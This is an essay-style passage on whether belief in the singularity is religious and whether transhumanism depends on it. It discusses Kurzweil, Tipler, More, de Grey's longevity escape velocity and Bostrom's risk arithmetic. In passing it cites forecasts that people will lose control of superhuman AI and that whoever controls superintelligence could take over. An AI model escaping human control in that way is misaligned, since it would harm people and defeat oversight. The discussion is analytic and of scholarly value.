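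The movements also disagree about what companies should do now. Yudkowsky wants them to stop, while others want them to go as fast as possible. Torres has argued that the two sides are closer than they look, because both expect advanced AI to bring either utopia or extinction. They do share that belief about the stakes, but it is much less than a shared ideology, because people can agree that a decision is enormously important and still want opposite outcomes.

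The thirteen people who commented in Hanson's debate belonged to the same circle. They mostly knew one another's work, and several were on the same mailing list, but they disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, how fast it would be, whether anyone could predict its results, and whether they should side with humanity if it went badly. They passed on to the AI companies a set of questions, a vocabulary and some of the money. Altman, Musk and Sutton have since given that vocabulary three different meanings.

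## Is the promise of the singularity a religious one?

Several scholars of religion think the vocabulary that reached the AI companies sounds much older than the mailing lists. One of them, Oliver Krüger, ends his survey, Krüger (2021), *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, by quoting a character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* who calls the singularity "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds."

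Calling the singularity religious can mean that the idea descends from Christianity, that it does for its believers what a religion does, or that people accept it on faith. These claims need different evidence, and one may be true without the others.

### Apocalypse and Rapture

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, coined the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the hopes he found in popular books by AI researchers, chiefly Moravec and Kurzweil. He found four features that these books share with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, whose writers expected God to overthrow a corrupt world. Both groups of writers divide the world sharply in two, feel alienated from it as it is, expect a transcendent new world to end the division, and expect its inhabitants to have purified bodies. In the modern version, evolution rather than God brings about the new world, which is virtual.

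The comparison fits Moravec well, since he expected machines to turn the whole universe into a single thinking entity. It fits Good badly, because he wanted his machine to save people from extinction and showed no distaste for the body. It is also hard to tell from a book whether its writer feels alienated. Someone who wants to cure arthritis dislikes one feature of the body and may be content with the rest of the world.

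Geraci also claimed that these writers borrowed their worldview directly from Judaism and Christianity. His best evidence comes from Japan, where Shinto priests consecrated some early factory robots and engineers were keen to give robots human form. American researchers were more inclined to imagine minds leaving their bodies behind. This contrast would make sense if engineers' religious surroundings influence their hopes, but Japan and America differ in many other ways.

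The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with modern American evangelicals, including Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* was a bestseller in the 1970s. Lindsey expected the Rapture, in which Christ takes believers up from the earth, then seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of peace, and finally a new heaven and earth. Believers would receive bodies that never aged or decayed, and he hinted that they could eat without gaining weight, something Kurzweil predicted a drug would make possible. Lindsey also expected Christ to break up the atoms of the galaxy and put them together again, which is similar to Kurzweil's sixth epoch, when intelligence reorganises the matter of the universe.

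However, the two men disagree completely about causes. Lindsey thought that technology magnified human wickedness and that only God could rescue the world, whereas Kurzweil expects technology to rescue it. Evangelicals also disagree among themselves. Rick Warren, whom Cole-Turner also discusses, thinks it futile to speculate about when Christ will return, and he calls the wish to become a god Satan's oldest temptation.

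### A faith without God

The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson focuses on what transhumanism does for people and concludes that it functions as a secular religion. She starts with Julian Huxley, who published *Religion without Revelation* thirty years before his essay on transhumanism. She then lists features that the movement shares with religions, such as the pursuit of perfection, the belief that the future will be better than the past, and a hope of transcendence. In her view, Kurzweil plays the part of a charismatic prophet.

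Her list is broad enough to include communism, which she compares with Huxley's project. Communists also pursued a perfect society and had charismatic leaders. It may be reasonable to call communism a religion, but in that sense a religion need not involve gods, worship or life after death. She also predicts that transhumanists will eventually develop their own rituals, which suggests they have few so far.

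Tirosh-Samuelson's account is more persuasive when she distinguishes between parts of transhumanism. She regards the effort to enhance people now, with drugs, implants and gene therapy, as straightforwardly secular. She finds the religious themes mainly in the hope of living forever inside computers, which is also the part of transhumanism closest to the singularity.

### From St Paul to Kurzweil

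The philosopher Michael Zimmerman (2008) argues in *The Singularity* that writers such as Kurzweil draw on the Christian doctrine of *theosis*, which holds that human beings can become like God. He traces the idea back to St Paul, who wrote that the whole creation was groaning as it waited to share the freedom of God's children. Luther wrote in 1515 that God becomes man "in order that man should become God."

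Hegel, who had trained as a Lutheran theologian, turned this into a theory of history. He thought *Geist*, meaning spirit or mind, begins as potential and produces nature, which at first seems alien to it. Human beings then come to understand nature, and through them *Geist* discovers that nature was intelligible all along. God therefore becomes fully real only through human history. Kurzweil's universe develops in much the same way, from dumb matter to matter that thinks, and he says that a universe saturated with intelligence is "about as close to God as I can imagine."

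Zimmerman distinguishes Kurzweil's view from Paul's and Hegel's. Paul thought people receive their new nature as a gift and cannot achieve it by effort. Hegel thought God becomes complete in humanity, while Kurzweil expects our successors to complete the process. Zimmerman compares humans in Kurzweil's account to relay runners about to hand over the baton.

This last difference could affect how people act. Hegel wrote that a great historical figure must trample "many an innocent flower", and Zimmerman asks whether people who believe they serve a cosmic purpose might feel entitled to do the same. The worry is a practical one, since Larry Page reportedly sees digital life as the desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

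Zimmerman's historical argument has a gap, since Zimmerman allows that the debt may be unwitting and does not show where Kurzweil got the idea of a thinking universe. People who think about intelligence and the far future might arrive at that idea without Luther's influence. But Zimmerman did not have to read God into Kurzweil's book, because Kurzweil writes about God in it himself.

### Who holds the belief

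Krüger thinks that critics often treat two groups as one. He uses "technological posthumanism" for the view that intelligent machines will replace people as the carriers of evolution, and he names Moravec, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler as its four main proponents. He traces transhumanism to a different group in 1960s California, including the futurist FM-2030 and the cryonics advocate Robert Ettinger. Transhumanists ask what human beings can become, and many try diets, drugs and other practical measures. For the posthumanists, Krüger writes, human immortality is "a welcome side effect" of the machines' progress. He adds that none of the four referred to the transhumanist movement before the early 2000s.

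Tipler is by far the most religious of them. He thinks that life will spread through the universe and that, as the universe collapses, the amount of information it processes will grow to infinity. He calls this final state the Omega Point, a term he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He identifies it with God and expects it to bring everyone who has ever lived back to life. Kurzweil's singularity is only a small step towards the Omega Point. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so the collapse that Tipler's theory requires now looks unlikely.

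If Krüger is right, belief in the singularity came into transhumanism largely from outside, and quotations from Moravec or Tipler are weak evidence of what Max More believes. This would help explain why the Transhumanist Declaration never mentions the singularity.

The division works better for the 1980s than for later years. Kurzweil has written books on how to live longer, and Krüger reports that he was taking 150 vitamin pills a day to reach the singularity alive, a very practical form of transhumanism. Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the idea of the singularity, was a transhumanist from the start. The two doctrines have different origins, but by the time of Hughes's 2013 survey many people held both.

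### A break in history

Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect history to reach a turning point that ends life as we know it. Krüger adds that both accounts include signs that the end is coming, such as the battles and plagues in the Book of Revelation and the technical milestones on Kurzweil's list. But long-range forecasts should include milestones, because they let others find out early if the forecast is wrong.

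Krüger also sees a contrast, since Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in detail while Vinge and Kurzweil say that nobody can see past the singularity. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out that Anselm of Canterbury wrote much the same about the light in which God dwells. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Warren thinks our brains cannot cope with the wonders of heaven, and Kurzweil still says a great deal about life after 2045.

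A few transhumanists have noticed the danger of appealing to mystery. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate, Damien Broderick complained that people end discussions by saying that nothing about the world after the singularity can be predicted, much as believers end them by appealing to the will of God. More's surge avoids this problem because he expects people to become posthuman in stages and does not think that knowledge stops at any stage.

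### Salvation from death

The hope of escaping death, which transhumanists rarely hide, is the closest resemblance to religion. Kurzweil has even speculated about using technology to bring back his dead father. But transhumanists usually promise something less than eternal life. Kurzweil says people will live as long as they want, and notes that this is "subtly different" from saying they will live for ever.

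The difference is larger than he suggests. If medicine ended ageing and everyone then had a one in 2,000 chance each year of dying from something else, such as an accident, half would be dead within about 1,400 years, and fewer than one in a hundred would live to 10,000. Backup copies of the mind might improve these odds, if a copy really is the same person, but nothing on Kurzweil's list could provide the guarantee of eternal life that Christians expect from God.

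### An elect

In Lindsey's Rapture, Christ takes believers and leaves everyone else behind. Krüger finds no equivalent among the posthumanist writers, who he says offer immortality to every living person, however they have behaved. The nearest Christian parallel he finds is the American Universalists, who declared in 1803 that God would finally restore the whole human family. Kurzweil grew up as a Unitarian, but Krüger gives this little weight because other writers reached the same conclusion without such an upbringing.

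Hughes disagrees. He thinks most singularitarians expect to be among the lucky, technically skilled people who merge with superintelligence while others are left behind. His best example is Moravec's warning that any being that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten."

Krüger and Hughes are each right about some of the writers. Yudkowsky's rule that singularitarians must share everyone else's fate supports Krüger, and Moravec's remark supports Hughes. Even in Moravec's future, though, people lose out because they are slow or unlucky, not because they have been judged wicked or unbelieving. Their exclusion looks more like unequal access to an expensive medicine than like the Last Judgment.

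### A date

In *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in First Things the day before one much-discussed date for the Second Coming, a religious commentator points out that both events are supposed to happen at a specific moment. Many Christians would reject this description of the Rapture. Even Lindsey said that only God knew the day, although he also thought everything could happen within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948.

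Astronomers predict the dates of eclipses, so setting a date is not in itself religious, but it becomes suspicious when the date seems to depend on what the forecaster wants. Around 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds nearly always predicted that immortality would arrive around the time they turned seventy. Krüger also describes Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 257 predictions about AI. Experts and non-experts gave similarly scattered answers, and both tended to expect human-level AI in fifteen to twenty years, no matter when they were writing.

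These results are a good reason to give little weight to a year just because an expert has named it. They count less against Kurzweil than against the colleagues Maes described, because he will be 97 in 2045.

A better test is how people respond when a predicted date passes. The first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and Cole-Turner describes how later generations revised their beliefs when this did not happen. Moravec and Minsky also moved their estimates, to 2050 or later. Kurzweil has kept his dates but changed what he expects to happen on them.

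### Faith and evidence

The commentator in First Things also argues that belief in the singularity rests on faith, at least in the sense used in the Letter to the Hebrews, "the evidence of things not seen." That sense is too broad to show that the belief is religious. A farmer who plants wheat hasn't seen next year's harvest either, but planting it is not usually an act of religious faith.

It is also not enough for a forecaster to point to past successes. Lindsey argued that ancient prophecies about Jesus had come true in detail and that readers should therefore trust the rest. Kurzweil cites his own record, but he, like Lindsey, decided what counted as a success.

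Unlike the Rapture, the singularity has a proposed mechanism that people can check without relying on whoever predicted it. Economists can measure whether the gains in Good's feedback loop are shrinking, and Vinge named developments that would lead him to bet against a singularity. Lindsey's prediction could be shown wrong only when its date passed.

The mechanism gives some reason to expect very capable machines, but none to think that they will be kind, or that filling the universe with intelligence is, as Kurzweil puts it, the universe's "destiny". Zimmerman mentions the biologist Stanley Salthe, who argues that the universe is heading for equilibrium and that evolution is only a roundabout route to that end. But physics doesn't cover what the universe is for, so neither Salthe's purpose nor Kurzweil's follows from it. On this point, Kurzweil does seem to rely on something like faith.

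### Whether the resemblance counts against the forecast

A prediction can resemble an old religious hope and still come true. In 2007 the stem-cell researcher Robert Lanza told a newspaper that making stem cells from a patient's skin would be "the Holy Grail" and "like turning lead into gold." Zimmerman rightly quotes this as an example of scientists using religious imagery, but the newspaper was reporting that researchers had just succeeded in reprogramming ordinary cells.

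The resemblance is more useful as a warning about how people form their beliefs. Hughes uses it this way in an essay on millennialism, the expectation of a coming perfect age. In the abstract, reproduced in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), he notes that people sometimes dismiss talk of technological utopia or catastrophe as millennial hysteria, and argues that secular forecasters share the typical biases of millennialists, who may overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe and may become fatalistic about it. He later complained that most singularitarians treated the singularity as beyond human control and assumed that wars, bans and incompetence were unlikely to stop it.

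Hughes also called Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" because a small group hoped to protect humanity by building a friendly superintelligence. He considered this magical thinking. Such a group may well exaggerate its own importance, but Yudkowsky has since lost confidence in the plan, which is hard to explain as faith in a saviour.

Prominent transhumanists have tried to distance themselves from the religious version of the singularity. Max More complained that discussions of the singularity mix technological utopia with Christian apocalypse, and Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a similar reason. In keeping with his principle of perpetual progress, More also rejects the idea of a final perfection. His posthumans would keep changing into further kinds of being, and he opposes Teilhard's idea that everything converges on God.

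The theologian Seth Villegas disagrees with More. In *The desire to upload* (2023), he argues that living for ever in digital form is a true endpoint of transhumanist thought. This seems mistaken, because someone who wants to stay alive to keep learning does not think that staying alive completes anything.

Villegas has a better point about evolution, which More takes as his model. Natural selection improves a species by replacing one generation with the next, so it depends on death. People who hope to live indefinitely want to improve without being replaced, so they need technology that changes them as thoroughly as evolution changes their descendants.

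### Believers in both

Some people accept the religious reading and see nothing wrong with it. Villegas cites a survey by Hughes in which 62 per cent of transhumanists said they were atheists or agnostics, but 24 per cent called themselves religious or spiritual. One of the largest transhumanist groups is the Mormon Transhumanist Association. In 2006 its members published a list of parallels between the singularity and the Mormon teaching on the Millennium. In it they suggested that people might be meant to resurrect one another, in which case scientists who did so would be carrying out God's plan.

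Mormons can say this more easily than most Christians, because their church teaches that people may progress until they become gods. But the idea of a duty to raise the dead is older than the transhumanist movement. The Russian Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, called it "the common task" and expected people to use science to bring back their ancestors. His followers, the cosmists, still hope to do so.

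These believers also show that transhumanism does not require atheism. *Christian Transhumanism and the Loss of Human Personhood*, a theological critique, identifies three presuppositions of non-theistic transhumanism: that nature is all there is, that human beings evolved from animals by natural selection, and that ethics is a byproduct of culture. Many transhumanists hold these views, but someone could reject all three and still think that ending ageing is possible and desirable.

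Most theological critics share the hope of transcendence but object to the idea that people can supply it for themselves. As Zimmerman explains, traditional Christians regard *theosis* as the work of God's grace, so a creature that engineers its own divinity has misunderstood what divinity is. The Vatican made a related point in January 2025, warning in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial intelligence, that people who turn to AI as a being greater than themselves risk making a substitute for God, and that they would really be worshipping humanity.

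This warning applies to Tipler, and to Kurzweil when he describes the universe waking up. It hardly applies to a patient who wants a gene therapy to give her another fifty healthy years, unless she also expects the therapy to give her life its meaning. Villegas concludes that the real conflict between Christian theology and transhumanism is over the supernatural, particularly how far God intervenes in history and directs what people do. A Christian who thinks God acts only through natural processes could regard a cure for ageing as one of them.

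## Does transhumanism logically require the singularity?

Someone who welcomes a cure for ageing, whether for religious or other reasons, seems free to doubt that the singularity will ever happen. Gayozzo Huamanchumo (2021), who founded a Peruvian think tank on transhumanism, sees a closer connection. In *Technological singularity and transhumanism*, he concludes that the two ideas are not synonymous but that the singularity is an eventuality that will allow transhumanism. But an event can allow something without being necessary for it, as when an inheritance allows a couple to buy a house they could also have saved up for.

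Three claims are at issue:

1. It is desirable to overcome human limits.
2. It is feasible to overcome them.
3. Greater-than-human intelligence, once it exists, will bring a runaway break with the past.

Transhumanists accept the first two claims. People who expect a singularity accept the third, and usually add that such intelligence is coming. Transhumanism logically requires the singularity only if nobody could consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third. One coherent counterexample would show that it doesn't, but finding a person who holds this combination of views isn't enough, because people sometimes contradict themselves.

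### Transhumanists who do without it

Max More denies that transhumanism requires the singularity. He writes that "no specific predictions" are essential to transhumanism, which involves goals but not particular means or schedules. He considers it a misconception that transhumanists set out to predict the future, but an excusable one, since Kurzweil and others make detailed forecasts. In his view, transhumanism depends only on a very general expectation that technology will keep advancing.

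More's method of thinking about the future fits this. 33rd Square reports that he uses a grid of ten scenarios, combining five degrees of change, from technological regression to a full singularity, with two ways change may come about, voluntary action or central direction. A transhumanist would have something to do in most of these scenarios. If progress were slow and the government authoritarian, for example, she might campaign for the right to try a new therapy.

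The content of the claims supports the founder's answer, though his word alone can't settle what follows from his philosophy. Suppose that people doubled the healthy human lifespan over the next five hundred years through a long series of routine improvements, and that computers never became much more intelligent than they are now. The first two claims would be true, but we would have learned nothing about the third.

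Max More slightly overstates the case when he writes that nobody can believe that a radical transformation of the human condition is possible and desirable while also believing that we are doomed. A patient may believe that an operation would be good for her and could succeed, and still expect to die during it. Likewise, a transhumanist could expect doom without contradicting herself.

James Hughes has built a political programme on the first two claims. In an interview published by IEET, he recalls that he and his allies had just begun to define "democratic transhumanism" when he wrote *Citizen Cyborg* in 2004, and that they later took the name "technoprogressive". They want access to enhancement, strong civil liberties and a fairly equal distribution of wealth and power. In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) defends enhancement against other progressives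 who oppose it. Their disagreement does not depend on the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Hughes can accept fast change, but a sudden singularity would be awkward for him because his programme needs change slow enough for voters to influence. Parliaments take years to pass a law, and health services take years to bring a new treatment to everyone who needs it. An intelligence explosion over a weekend would leave no time for either. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* describes the institute's attitude over twenty years as accepting that the future would accelerate while trying to resist "millennialist fever dreams."

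*james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), a critic's blog post, quotes Hughes as writing that many transhumanists outside the singularitarian subculture had begun to work seriously on regulation and security. Another critic, writing in The New Atlantis, objected that Hughes never explains why fatalism about technology is so common among transhumanists if their philosophy doesn't encourage it. The question is fair, and the answer may be that people who like to think about the far future tend to enjoy dramatic versions of it. If so, the fatalism comes from who joins the movement, not from what the philosophy implies.

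The views of Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist, are especially relevant because he had worked in artificial intelligence before turning to biology, and he advised Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, he said he wasn't sure that a singularity would be a good thing, and that progress might be "too fast" (de Grey, 2007, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*). He thought the defeat of ageing would be less dramatic than a singularity, and more likely. He said progress would be slower if nobody had invented computers, but that this would be okay in some sense. He also preferred Julian Huxley's idea of transcending our previous humanity incrementally while remaining human.

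De Grey's chief doubt about the singularity was that people might lose interest. Aviation went from the Wright brothers to supersonic airliners but stopped short of flying cars because, he said, "we can't be bothered". People could lose interest in research on ageing too, so this doubt doesn't favour one project over the other. But someone who shared it could still think that ending ageing was possible and worthwhile. Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* quotes the transhumanist Michael Anissimov, who also separated the two ideas. He expected people to live for centuries and thought that this had very little to do with the singularity.

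These examples mostly concern longer lives, but transhumanists with larger aims can also do without a singularity. Ted Chu, a former chief economist at General Motors, thinks humanity has a transitory role in the universe and ought to help bring its posthuman successors into existence. Yet in *What Is the Singularity?*, Chu (2014) gives two reasons why his book on the subject mentions the singularity only in passing. He doubts that the future will be incomprehensible, because posthumans could explain it to us with metaphors, as we could explain nuclear power to hunter-gatherers. He also complains that the idea is neutral and gives nobody a reason to want what it predicts.

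Chu is a less clear counterexample than de Grey, because he accepts that intelligence may explode and denies only that this would be a break from the past. Still, his case shows that a person can hope for beings far beyond us without expecting history to become incomprehensible when they arrive.

### People who expect it and don't want it

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) believes that machines could soon surpass us and that the consequences would be disastrous. He argues that people should "close the gates" to superintelligence and build something else instead. This implies that he doesn't think a singularity is certain, since there would then be no point in trying to stop it. Readers can agree with him without wanting radical life extension or brain implants.

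Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic than Aguirre, but they are a weaker counterexample. Their main conclusion, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that by default people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. They want a worldwide ban. However, Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they also seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to help the planet through the transition. They favour enhancing people partly because they fear superhuman AI, so not everyone who dreads superintelligence is an opponent of transhumanism.

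A person may also expect an intelligence explosion without wanting it or trying to prevent it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats it as a source of problems that people should start working on, including takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. A government official could work on all of these problems without having an opinion about human enhancement.

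The implication fails in this direction because the third claim is a forecast, and a forecast doesn't establish what people should want. The third claim therefore can't imply the first. Whether it implies the second depends on how the superhuman intelligence comes about. If the first superhuman mind is a person with an altered brain, then at least one human limit can be overcome, but if it is a computer, it may still be impossible to improve human brains very much.

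### Thirty years left

Transhumanism may still depend on the singularity in practice. Its goals might be achievable without it, but harder to reach. Many people think that only superintelligence could end ageing soon enough to help them.

Suppose a woman has thirty years left to live by today's standards, and that each calendar year medicine adds 0.2 of a year to her remaining life. Let *R* be the years she has now, *g* the years medicine adds per calendar year, and *T* the time she will actually live. Over *T* years medicine adds *gT*, so:

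*T* = *R* + *gT*, which gives *T* = *R*/(1 − *g*) = 30/0.8 = 37.5.

Medical progress during her thirty years gives her six more, progress during those six gives her another 1.2, and so on, but the additions soon become negligible. This is the same sum as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, with *k* equal to 0.2. She gains only seven and a half years in total, and faster progress helps surprisingly little until it becomes very fast.

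| Years medicine adds per calendar year | Further life for someone with 30 years left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years |
| 0.2 | 37.5 years |
| 0.25 | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 60 years |
| 0.9 | 300 years |
| 1 | No limit set by ageing |

The 0.25 in the table is close to the historical rate. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, reports that the highest national life expectancy had risen very steadily for 150 years, by about three months a year. Even this rate overstates her prospects, because it measures life expectancy at birth, and much of the rise came from saving children, which doesn't help a woman of fifty.

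If medicine added a year to her life expectancy every year, she would always have thirty years left. De Grey calls this longevity escape velocity. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he also expresses it in terms of the risk of dying, which rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age over the ages when most people die. Without medical progress, a woman with a 5 per cent chance of dying at eighty would have a chance of about 5.5 per cent at eighty-one. If medicine reduced the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, it would more than offset this rise, and her risk at eighty-one would be 4.95 per cent, slightly less than the year before.

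De Grey thinks this will take a series of therapies that repair the damage that accumulates in the body, which he sorts into seven categories, rather than just slowing its build-up. If the first therapies extended healthy life by 30 per cent, he argues, their first users would gain about twenty years, in which scientists could develop better ones. Patients wouldn't need a complete cure as long as each improvement arrived before the last one wore off. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, De Grey (2007) expected complete control of ageing to take centuries, but thought that therapies giving middle-aged people thirty extra youthful years would have the same effect within a few decades.

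Escape velocity can be sustained by medical progress at a constant rate, whereas an intelligence explosion requires progress to speed up. A person's life becomes open-ended if medicine keeps adding one year of life expectancy per year. De Grey even predicted that beyond a threshold he named the "Methuselarity", the rate of improvement needed to keep ahead of ageing would fall.

So escape velocity is a coherent way to achieve a central transhumanist aim without a singularity, which is all the logical test requires. Whether it will come in time is much less certain. Life expectancy would have to rise four times as fast as it has historically, and that rate did not accelerate when antibiotics or computers arrived. In 2004 several prominent gerontologists thought that extending life by more than about 30 per cent was out of the question. De Grey thought that effective therapies were at least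 25 years away and might be 100. He also hoped that, with perhaps $100 million a year, scientists could treble the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. They did not do so in that time, but they did not receive that funding either.

### Surgery or a slower cure

Bostrom makes the best case for relying on superintelligence instead. His 2026 paper compares it to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease. People who refuse the surgery are not safe, because about 170,000 people die every day as things are, and everyone now alive is on course to follow. He assumes that the average person has forty years left. If superintelligence found a way to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once.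 Launching it now gives people a longer life on average than never launching it if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't treat this startling result as a recommendation to launch at once. When he allows for safety research, he often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause before using it fully. He also sets aside the interests of people not yet born. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent future generations will accept far less risk.

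Even for people now alive, the 97 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence would more or less abolish ageing and that medicine would not do so without it. If superintelligence gave people only twenty more years, the comparison would be between sixty years and forty, and the greatest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. If instead medicine had a 50 per cent chance of abolishing ageing without superintelligence, in time for the average person to benefit, average life expectancy without superintelligence would be halfway between 40 and 1,400 years, or 720. The greatest acceptable risk would then fall to about 49 per cent. At his 2006 talk, de Grey put the chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years at 50 per cent, given good funding, so this assumption is optimistic but not absurd.

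Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, because most people would still be alive. The strength of the practical argument depends heavily on how likely such a breakthrough is, but he gives no probability for it, although he models the progress of safety research in four separate phases. He says only that the breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away.

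It is also unclear how much intelligence can speed up medicine. Bostrom expects AI just short of human level to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to spread worldwide. A superintelligence would design better treatments and might need fewer trials to find one that worked. But observing a drug's effects over twenty years takes twenty years, and patients may not want to rely on a simulation instead. This delay needn't keep new treatments from people dying of old age, who have good reason to accept them without long-term testing.

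The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, writes in *full speed ahead* of his prospects of surviving to 65 "rather than being killed before then in an AI apocalypse". He and Bostrom could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about what to do, because they would assign different values to *x*.

If Bostrom is right, many people now alive need superintelligence to escape ageing, but they don't need a runaway singularity. An AI far better than any human biologist might take twenty years to bring ageing under control and leave the rest of life quite recognisable. Bostrom's calculation doesn't depend on intelligence continuing to rise after the cure, or on the future becoming impossible to understand.

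### Would a superhuman person be a singularity?

Another argument relies on the definitions of the two ideas. Transhumanists want to greatly enhance the human intellect, and Vinge counted biological enhancement among his routes to the singularity. If transhumanists succeeded in making posthuman intellects, they would have created greater-than-human intelligence, which would seem to amount to the singularity.

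Whether transhumanism logically requires the singularity depends on which part of Vinge's idea is essential, and his 1993 essay gives two answers. In one passage, Vinge writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later he imagines hardware levelling off, and regrets that there would never be "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". He could treat the two as the same because he thought that superhuman minds would make progress much faster and would create still more intelligent minds in less and less time. But that is a prediction, and a mind could be superhuman without doing either.

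Human enhancement could quite easily happen without a singularity. For example, a treatment might make everyone who took it cleverer than any human being who has ever lived, but work only once. The patients might cure many diseases, then look for a second treatment and find that the brain could not be improved further without a larger skull. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on an earlier article, defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. This treatment would produce only one generation of more intelligent people, so it would not meet that definition.

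The answer also depends on how far above human intelligence a mind must be for the singularity to have occurred. People with doctorates and good workstations, Vinge's example, already existed before he gave his talk, so a useful definition must require much greater intelligence than theirs. Many people who want better memories or quicker minds don't want that much enhancement.

The definitional argument therefore doesn't prove that transhumanism requires the singularity, but it does show that anyone who thinks posthuman intellects are feasible must accept that people could one day meet the first of Vinge's conditions. If she also accepts his prediction about what such intellects would do, she must accept that a singularity is possible. She can still deny that it will happen, because people may never make such minds even if they could. But she can't ignore the possibility, and to reject it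 she needs a reason to think that enhanced minds would not quickly produce better ones, such as More's argument that people and organisations change slowly.

### Pearce's biological explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) describes a kind of recursive self-improvement in human beings. He predicts that prospective parents will choose among embryos by their genes, and later have the genes altered, so that each generation is cleverer and happier than the last and better able to design the next. Pearce expects this to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and says it would be "not a BioSingularity". Children have to grow up before they can improve on their parents' work, so at 25 years to a generation, three centuries would allow only twelve rounds.

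He expects much faster change from adults who edit their own genes. He predicts that later this century "biohackers" will alter their own senses, moods, motivation and intelligence, and will use the intelligence they gain to make further alterations. They won't need to understand all three billion letters of the genome, because software will do most of the detailed work, much as it does for people who use computers without writing machine code. He expects growth to be almost unnoticeable at first and then explosive.

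Pearce's best example also shows how slow the work might be. In 1999 Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B. The mice learned better, but they also seemed more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the experiment on herself and then adds a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to reduce the pain. That change might have side effects too, and he admits that the factors to consider would soon multiply. He points out that proper trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades, and that everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique, so a change that suited one person might not suit another.

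Suppose a biohacker needs two years to find out whether each alteration has worked, and each one makes her 3 per cent more capable. After sixty years and thirty alterations, she would be about 2.4 times as capable as when she started. That would be remarkable, and the growth is exponential, but it is hardly an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require the alterations to take less time, or produce larger gains, as she became more capable.

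Pearce answers that people could test genetic changes on a computer first. He thinks they will use AI to improve their genes, then use their improved minds to make better AI, and so on. This might well speed up progress. But a program that could predict how a new gene would change someone's thinking would need a very detailed model of a human brain, and whoever could build one would probably be close to building a machine that thinks. Pearce's intelligence explosion therefore depends more on computers the faster it goes, and becomes more like the one Good described.

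Pearce resists this conclusion because he believes that digital computers have no experiences and never will have any significant ones. In his view, a mind that can't feel can't understand what matters to those who do, so true superintelligence would have to be conscious. He thinks superintelligence requires six abilities, and faster processors would improve only the one that existing IQ tests measure. His case depends partly on the idea that brains use quantum effects, which he acknowledges is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that such effects would last no more than about a ten-trillionth of a second in a warm brain. Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, a machine might not need experiences to design better machines.

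Pearce also asks whether the explosion he describes counts as a singularity in more than a metaphorical sense. He worries that people who talk about "The Singularity" are turning their ignorance into a vaguely defined apocalyptic event. He says the world beyond it might be too strange for unenhanced people to understand, but he wonders what empirical content that claim has and leaves the question unanswered.

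Pearce's essay supports both halves of the definitional argument. The children of his slow route would eventually be superhuman without any runaway, so enhancement can happen without a singularity. His fast route shows that a runaway might begin with people who only wanted to improve themselves. Speed isn't essential to Pearce's main goal of abolishing suffering, which would still be achieved if it took a thousand years. He regrets the delay, since billions of people and animals would suffer in the meantime, and he thinks that messy political compromises may last for centuries.

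### Who needs it

Kurzweil's version of transhumanism depends on a singularity more than any other. He wants people now alive to merge with machines and become a million times more intelligent, and they would not live to see this if improvement came gradually over many generations. He has more recently defined the singularity as this merger.

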